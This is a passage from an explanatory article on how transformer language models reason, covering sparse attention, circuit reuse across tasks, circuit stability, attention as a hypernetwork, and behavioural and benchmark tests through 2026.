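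According to Ding, DSA reportedly cut the cost of training and running models on long texts by more than half, while performance on standard tests stayed comparable to that of the previous full-attention model. This suggests that the heads can skip most tokens without much harm, but not that skipping them improves reasoning. The indexer also still has to examine every token to decide which ones to skip.

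Long chains of thought are a harder test than finding a fact in a document, because errors in selection can accumulate. Suppose a model has a 0.01% chance at each step of missing a token it needs, and can never recover from a miss. Over 30,000 steps, it would fail about 95% of the time. In *Less Is More*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that two earlier methods missed important tokens in this way. They tested Qwen3-8B on an AIME problem with up to 32,000 generated tokens, and each method could keep 4,000 of them. One method retained about 75% of the total attention weight and the other less than 65%, and both got worse as the text grew.

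Earlier methods often chose tokens separately for each head, but Yang and colleagues found that in reasoning models, the important tokens were largely the same across heads in the same layer. Their method, LessIsMore, needs no further training. It combines the tokens selected for each head into one list, which later layers reuse, and reserves part of the list for the most recent tokens. On the AIME 2024 problems, it could skip up to 87.5% of tokens with no loss of accuracy, and it made generation up to 1.6 times faster. With Qwen3 and distilled DeepSeek models, accuracy generally matched or exceeded that of full attention.

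The success of LessIsMore shows that a model can often write a long solution while attending to a small shared set of earlier tokens, which fits the finding that a few sentences in a chain of thought matter more than the rest. But the model learned to reason with full attention and still uses it in some layers, and LessIsMore compensates for what sparse selection tends to lose. The result is evidence that a model can still reason with sparse attention, but it doesn't show that reasoning depends on sparsity.

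### When a model must read everything first

Some tasks require a model to gather information from the whole input before it knows what to look up. Ding gives the example of debugging a large program, where a model may have to follow calls across many files to work out which function is at fault before it can find and read that function. To study this mathematically, Ding uses Andreev's function, whose input is a table of N bits and several other blocks of bits. The parity of each block gives one binary digit of an address, and the answer is the table entry at that address.

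For example, suppose the table is 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, with positions counted from zero, and the blocks are 10, 11 and 01. Their parities are 1, 0 and 1, which form the address 101, or 5 in decimal. The entry at position 5 is 0. Changing any bit in any block changes the address, so a model can't safely ignore any bit.

A transformer with full attention can solve this task in two layers. The first gathers the blocks to calculate the address, and the second looks up the entry. Ding's theorem covers models in which every layer uses top-k attention, whatever rule the indexer uses to score pairs of positions and however the layers process the selected tokens. If the number of layers L is fixed and k grows more slowly than N^(1/(L − 1)), accuracy on random inputs falls towards 50%, the level of guessing. The theorem assumes that each layer has a fixed number of indexers and that the information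 each position can hold grows only slowly with N.

The result holds even when information from every token can reach the output. If each position reads k others in each of L layers, the output can draw on up to k^L tokens. With three layers and a table of a million entries, a k of a little over 100 is enough to reach them all. But the theorem's threshold grows with the square root of N, which is 1,000 for a table of that size, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This is roughly because the model can't select the right table entry until it has the address, so if the last layer does the lookup, only L − 1 layers are left for gathering the address. A connection between two tokens is therefore not enough if the information arrives too late to guide the next selection, as can happen with the bridge entity in a two-hop question.

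However, the theorem doesn't show a practical limit on today's models. Ding also proves that a sparse model can solve the task perfectly if k^(L − 1) is larger than N. With k = 2,048, three layers are enough for tables of up to about 4 million entries, and deployed models have dozens of layers. Two layers can be enough for a table of a million entries if each position can store at least 2,048 bits, and a large model's residual stream can hold more than that. Training might still fail to find these solutions, but the theorem doesn't cover training. It also covers only a single pass, whereas a model with a chain of thought could write down the address before looking up the entry.

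Ding nevertheless suggests that sparse attention may help explain why open models have fallen further behind closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Ding puts the lag for open models with sparse attention at about six months in late 2026. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but open and closed developers also differ in many other ways, including computing power and training data, which Ding acknowledges play a role. Comparing otherwise identical models with full and sparse attention would test the idea far better, especially on tasks such as debugging, where a model has to work out what to look for.

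## Whether the same pathway serves many tasks

Besides comparing full and sparse attention, we can look for general procedures by changing the task. If a model has one procedure for picking an item from a list, it should use the same components to pick out names in one prompt and colours in another, and rewording the prompt should make little difference. If the model handles each kind of prompt separately, the components should change with the wording.

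### One circuit for names and colours

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) compared how GPT-2 Medium handles the Mary-and-John task and a task in which the prompt describes three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. To find the attention heads that contribute to each answer, they patched one route between heads at a time.

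| Step | Names | Colours |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a repeated word | "John" occurs twice | "pencil" occurs twice |
| Direct the copying | Inhibition heads steer it away from "John" | Content gatherer heads steer it towards the pencil's colour |
| Copy the answer | Mover heads copy "Mary" | Mostly the same mover heads copy "blue" |

The two circuits together contained 32 different heads, and 25 (78%) were in both. The name circuit also had three inhibition heads and a head that lowers the score of whatever it attends to. The colour circuit had three content gatherer heads instead.

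GPT-2 Medium always ranked the right name above the wrong one but gave the right colour only 49.6% of the time. It always chose one of the three colours in the question, so guessing would have scored 33%. The inhibition heads were also active in the colour task, but they spread their attention over all the colours instead of concentrating on the wrong ones. To repair the circuit, Merullo and colleagues forced these heads, and the score-lowering head, to divide their attention between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes. The mover heads then attended less to the wrong colours, just as they attend less to a repeated name.

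The repair rules out two of the three colours, which gives away the answer, so the 93.7% doesn't measure an ability the model already had. But the repair shows that the mover heads respond to the inhibition signal in the same way whether it concerns names or colours. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model can't produce the right signal itself because the inhibition heads run before the information about which object to look for is complete. Models can fail two-hop questions for a similar reason, when they identify the bridge entity too late for the second lookup.

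### Shared components without a shared procedure

An overlap of 78% is hard to interpret without knowing how much unrelated tasks overlap. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* argues that two tasks may share a component simply because every task needs it. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks tested, which ranged from addition to science questions. Fourteen were MLPs and three were attention heads, and one of those heads attended mostly to the start marker.

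The circuits depended more on the search method than on the task. The study measured overlap by dividing the number of components two circuits shared by the number found in either. Circuits that two search methods found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while circuits that a single method found for different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Addition did have distinctive components, though. Removing those found only in its circuit reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks.

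This criticism weakens Merullo and colleagues' result less than one might expect, because they compared only attention heads, and the components that every task shares are mostly MLPs. They also point out that a circuit for comparing years shares essentially no heads with the name circuit in GPT-2 small. But the two tasks they compared both end with copying a word from the prompt, so the tasks may share some heads because their answers take the same form.

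*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) found that attention heads selected using symbolic prompts also affected the answers to natural-language prompts, which suggests partial reuse. However, both kinds of prompt required a "yes" or "no", so the shared heads could be processing the evidence or only preparing the answer.

A search can also combine two separate mechanisms into one circuit, so a circuit that works on two tasks may contain a different pathway for each. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with a mixture of addition problems and questions about which object is in which box. The circuit found using addition alone had a faithfulness of 92% on addition and −17% on the boxes, which is worse than having no circuit. The circuit found using the mixture scored 92% on addition and 70% on the boxes.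 Only 28% of its edges were in both the circuit found using addition alone and the one found using the boxes alone, and nearly all the others were in just one of the two.

### When the wording changes

The Mary-and-John circuit is usually described as three steps: find the names, rule out any that are repeated, and output the one that remains. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) wrote prompts on which this procedure should fail. In one, they inserted "Mary was happy" before the sentence in which John gives someone a drink. Both names then occur twice, so ruling out repeated names leaves no answer. GPT-2 small still gave "Mary" about 89% of the total probability it assigned to the two names.

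| Times "Mary" occurs | Logit difference, full model | Logit difference, circuit alone | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

On the new prompts, the circuit did better than the full model it was supposed to explain. Nainani and colleagues traced this to their test method, which replaced everything outside the circuit with average values. This left the heads that detect repetition with useful input from only one position, the second "John", so they could mark only "John" as repeated, which happened to give the right answer. In the full model, one of the inhibition heads divided its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John".

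Nainani and colleagues then searched for circuits using the new prompts. These circuits contained every component of the original, and their edges overlapped with the original's by 92% and 85%. The model reuses its components when the wording changes, but the three-step description doesn't explain how they produce the answer.

Other tasks show less reuse. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* compared 136 pairs of task variants across three models. In 43 pairs, the circuit found for each variant also worked on the other. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits transferred, and in 7 pairs neither did. One-way transfer could mean that one mechanism includes the other or that two different mechanisms partly overlap.

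The circuits for continuing a repeated sequence, the standard test for induction heads, worked in both directions in all nine pairs. The circuits for the box questions depended on the item's position in the list. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found using questions about the first item had 93% faithfulness on those questions but only 27% on questions about the eighth. This fits Gur-Arieh and colleagues' finding that models use different retrieval mechanisms at different positions in a list.

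### Using circuits to predict errors

If a model changes its circuit when it shouldn't, it may also make more mistakes. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, tested this by dividing tasks into subtasks and measuring the importance of every edge in each:

c(e) = average error without edge e − average error of the full model

Sun then ranked the edges by importance and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Circuit stability is the average correlation between pairs of subtasks.

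For addition, the subtasks were the 64 combinations of lengths for two numbers of one to eight digits each. Sun counted circuits as similar if their correlation was at least 0.6. By that measure, the circuits in Gemma-2-2b fell into about five groups, including one for problems where the first number was longer and another for problems where the second was. Swapping the two numbers' lengths changed accuracy by more than 20% in some cases, even though order doesn't affect a sum.

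Whether a circuit should change depends on the task. Adding brackets to a logical expression that contains only "true", "false" and "not" never changes the answer, but in the small model phi-1.5 it changed the circuit and reduced accuracy by 40%. When an expression also contains "and", brackets can change the answer. The model again used different circuits with and without brackets, but its accuracy was much more stable.

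These results show a correlation in a few models, and the groups depend on the cutoff. At a cutoff of 0.4, all 64 addition circuits form a single group. High stability also doesn't guarantee correct answers. For example, the bracket-counting circuit that Gao and colleagues found could apply the same rule to every list and still fail on long ones.

De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, used circuits to predict which problems a model would get right. They gave 13 models the same addition and subtraction problems, written in digits and in words. For each format, they identified the 1% of MLP neurons that contributed most to the model's answers.

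| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the circuit for digits |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 |

Two random sets, each containing 1% of the neurons, would have an overlap of about 0.005, so all three overlaps are well above chance. But an overlap of 0.145 means that only about a quarter of the neurons in one circuit are also in the other. Models with more overlap between English and digits were more accurate in English (a correlation of 0.75). The correlation was weaker for Spanish and not statistically significant for Italian.

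When the digit circuit contributed little to an answer in words, the answer was almost always wrong. Answers were more likely to be right when the circuit contributed a lot, but they could still be wrong. The digit circuit therefore seems close to necessary for solving problems in words, but isn't sufficient.

A simpler measure, the model's uncertainty about its next token, predicted correctness at least as well as the circuit measure. In Llama-3.1-8B, it explained 11.9% of the variation in correctness in English, compared with 11.0% for the circuit measure, and 20.4% compared with 5.3% in Spanish. The circuit measure has the advantage of connecting an error to a particular part of the model. Naganna and colleagues studied shared arithmetic neurons and found that the overlap between formats was highest in a small core and fell as they included less important neurons.

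Both studies concern MLP neurons, which can add numbers only after attention has brought them together. De Varda and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say which computation the neurons perform. An answer in Italian could be wrong because attention doesn't bring the numbers together correctly, or because the model doesn't convert the words into a form its arithmetic neurons can use.

### Attention weights as a code for operations

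Reuse may be easier to see in combinations of heads than in single heads. Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Attention as a Hypernetwork*, rearrange the formula for an attention layer to show this. Suppose the layer has several heads, and head h gives position j a weight of Aₕ(i, j) when it reads from position i. Let Mₕ be the matrix that combines the head's value and output matrices, and x(j) the residual stream at j. The output at i is

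Σⱼ [Σₕ Aₕ(i, j) Mₕ] x(j)

The part in square brackets is a single matrix, the sum of the heads' fixed matrices, each multiplied by that head's attention weight. With two heads, weights of 1 and 0 apply the first head's matrix alone, while weights of 0.5 and 0.5 apply the average of the two. The weights across heads therefore act as a code that selects an operation for each pair of positions. Schug and colleagues call attention a hypernetwork, a network that sets the weights of another network.

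This code shows which heads attend to the same position, and so what the layer does with the information there, whereas an ordinary attention map shows where one head attends. The layer uses the same set of matrices for every pair of positions, so it can apply an operation learned in one context to others.

The formula holds for any attention layer with several heads, even in a model that has memorized all its answers. To test whether training produces reusable codes, Schug and colleagues built a symbolic version of Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which people complete a grid of shapes. Each panel contains four numbers from 0 to 7 instead of shapes. Four rules, such as adding two numbers and wrapping round after 7, determine how the numbers change along each row. The model sees eight panels and has to predict all four numbers in the ninth, which a random guess would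 get right once in 4,096 attempts. The numbers are in a different order in each column, so the model must work out which ones belong together.

Large enough transformers, trained on enough data but without a quarter of the rule combinations, solved about 80% of the problems that used the withheld combinations. A simple classifier trained to recognize rules from the codes on familiar combinations could also recognize them on new ones, especially in later layers. In one version of the model, addition and subtraction had very similar codes.

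These results are good evidence that the codes carry information about the rules, but a classifier can't show that the model uses them. So Schug and colleagues also changed the mechanism. Models with a single head, which can't mix operations, did noticeably worse on new combinations. But a single head also can't attend in several patterns at once, which could explain the drop. In another experiment, they let the codes select nonlinear operations, which do more than compute weighted sums. This improved results on new combinations, particularly for small models and limited data. The modified design also normalized the weights differently, and a separate test on logic problems showed that the design needed both changes.

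The models in these experiments could combine known operations in new ways but showed no sign of learning new ones as they went. On the logic problems, they handled new combinations of familiar terms, but none could handle combinations of terms absent from training. Each rule in the Raven-style test has at most 64 possible pairs of inputs, so a model could store it as a table. The study predates Chang and colleagues' definition of coverage and doesn't establish how many of the new combinations substitution could reach.

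This kind of reuse doesn't require sparse attention, since a code can combine many heads. Like the symbolic heads in Llama, this reuse suggests that attention can help determine which operation a model performs as well as which tokens it uses. Schug and colleagues trained their models from scratch on controlled data and leave open whether large language models develop similar codes.

### Behavioural tests before 2026

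Outside researchers can't inspect the pathways in closed models, so they have mostly studied how these models behave when a problem changes. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple turned school maths problems into templates and varied the names and numbers. Accuracy differed between versions and tended to fall when the numbers changed. Adding an irrelevant remark, such as a note that some of the kiwis in a problem were smaller than average, reduced accuracy by up to 65%.

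Critics replied that chance could explain some of the variation between versions. Each version had 100 questions, so the score of a model that solves 80% of such problems would typically vary by about 4 percentage points. Chance can't explain the largest drops caused by irrelevant remarks, so those drops are better evidence that the models were responding to familiar cues.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), also from Apple, tested reasoning models on puzzles that can be made arbitrarily large. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Beyond a certain size, the models' accuracy fell to zero, even when the prompt supplied the algorithm. The models also wrote less reasoning as they approached this size, although they had not reached their output limit.

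Lawsen's reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), pointed out that some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Lawsen also argued that listing every move could exceed a model's output limit, and reported that models could instead write a short program to produce the moves. Even without an output limit, small error rates add up over a long list. A ten-disk Tower of Hanoi requires 1,023 moves, so a model with a 0.1% chance of error on each move would complete it only 36% of the time. Such a model would fail more from occasional errors than from lacking the procedure. However, these errors don't explain why the models in the study wrote less on harder puzzles.

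Failures like these have often been poor predictors of what later models could do. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles in which a system infers a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new grid. In May 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0%, and *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) described scores below 5% as probably noise. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

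De Varda and colleagues' results show that some models are still sensitive to wording, but those models had at most 32 billion parameters and no further training in reasoning.

### What the results of 2026 add

Some recent tests require a system to discover the problem as well as solve it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes interactive environments in which a system has to explore, infer the goal, work out how the environment behaves and plan its actions. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says that the test's creators were building hundreds of "never-before-seen" environments for it. When the test launched in March 2026, people could solve all of the environments, and frontier models scored under 1%.

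By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to the same ARC Prize results. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, November 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

Remembering similar puzzles would not be enough if the environments are really new, because the system has to use what it learns during the test. However, developers had eight months to train models on similar tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that earlier versions of the benchmark became vulnerable to training aimed at them, although those versions used fixed puzzles. The result also depends on the setup around the model, since Astra scored almost 30 percentage points higher with one setup than with the other.

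*TheoPhysEval* (2026) tests AI agents on unpublished, research-level problems in theoretical physics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave the right final answer to 49 of 50. Graders first marked several of these answers wrong, but the errors turned out to be in the human solutions. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) found similar problems with other tests. When experts re-graded the answers, they found broken evaluations, and models scored close to the maximum on leading benchmarks.

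The physics problems were unpublished, so the models could not have memorized their solutions. But the agents could use the tools a physicist would have, and the test graded only their final answers, so a right answer doesn't show which steps the model performed itself and which it left to a program.

AI systems have also proved theorems that had been open for decades. In December 2026, Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions in number theory from the 1980s. According to *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (Radar Digital, December 2026), a team of AI agents did the work under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano, and a computer checked the main theorems.

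Pattern matching in Chang and colleagues' sense doesn't easily explain such results, because no obvious chain of swaps leads from the training data to a long proof that nobody had found. This is a judgement about plausibility, since outsiders can't calculate coverage for these models, but a pattern-matching explanation would require an extraordinary amount of hidden overlap with the training data.

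The individual steps could still be familiar, since a proof can combine hundreds of standard arguments in an order nobody has tried. A system that can check its own work could also solve problems that the model usually fails to solve in one attempt. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds and a checker rejects all the failures, 5,000 independent attempts will find a solution more than 99% of the time.

These successes show that systems built on transformers can solve new problems, but not how much sparse attention pathways contribute. Long written reasoning, tools and cooperation between agents could all be essential. Nobody has traced the successes to particular attention pathways, and doing so would be difficult with current methods. Attribution graphs often fail to give a satisfying explanation even for short prompts, and solving a research problem can take many thousands of forward passes.

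Researchers could take an open model that writes out solutions to new problems and use simple tasks to identify a pathway, such as one that binds values to variables. They could then disable it only at the steps of a long solution that need that operation. If the pathway is general, those steps should fail across different subjects while unrelated steps still work. Replacing the pathway's output with its output from another problem should also change the result predictably, as it does when a calculated sum replaces the answer to a question about months.
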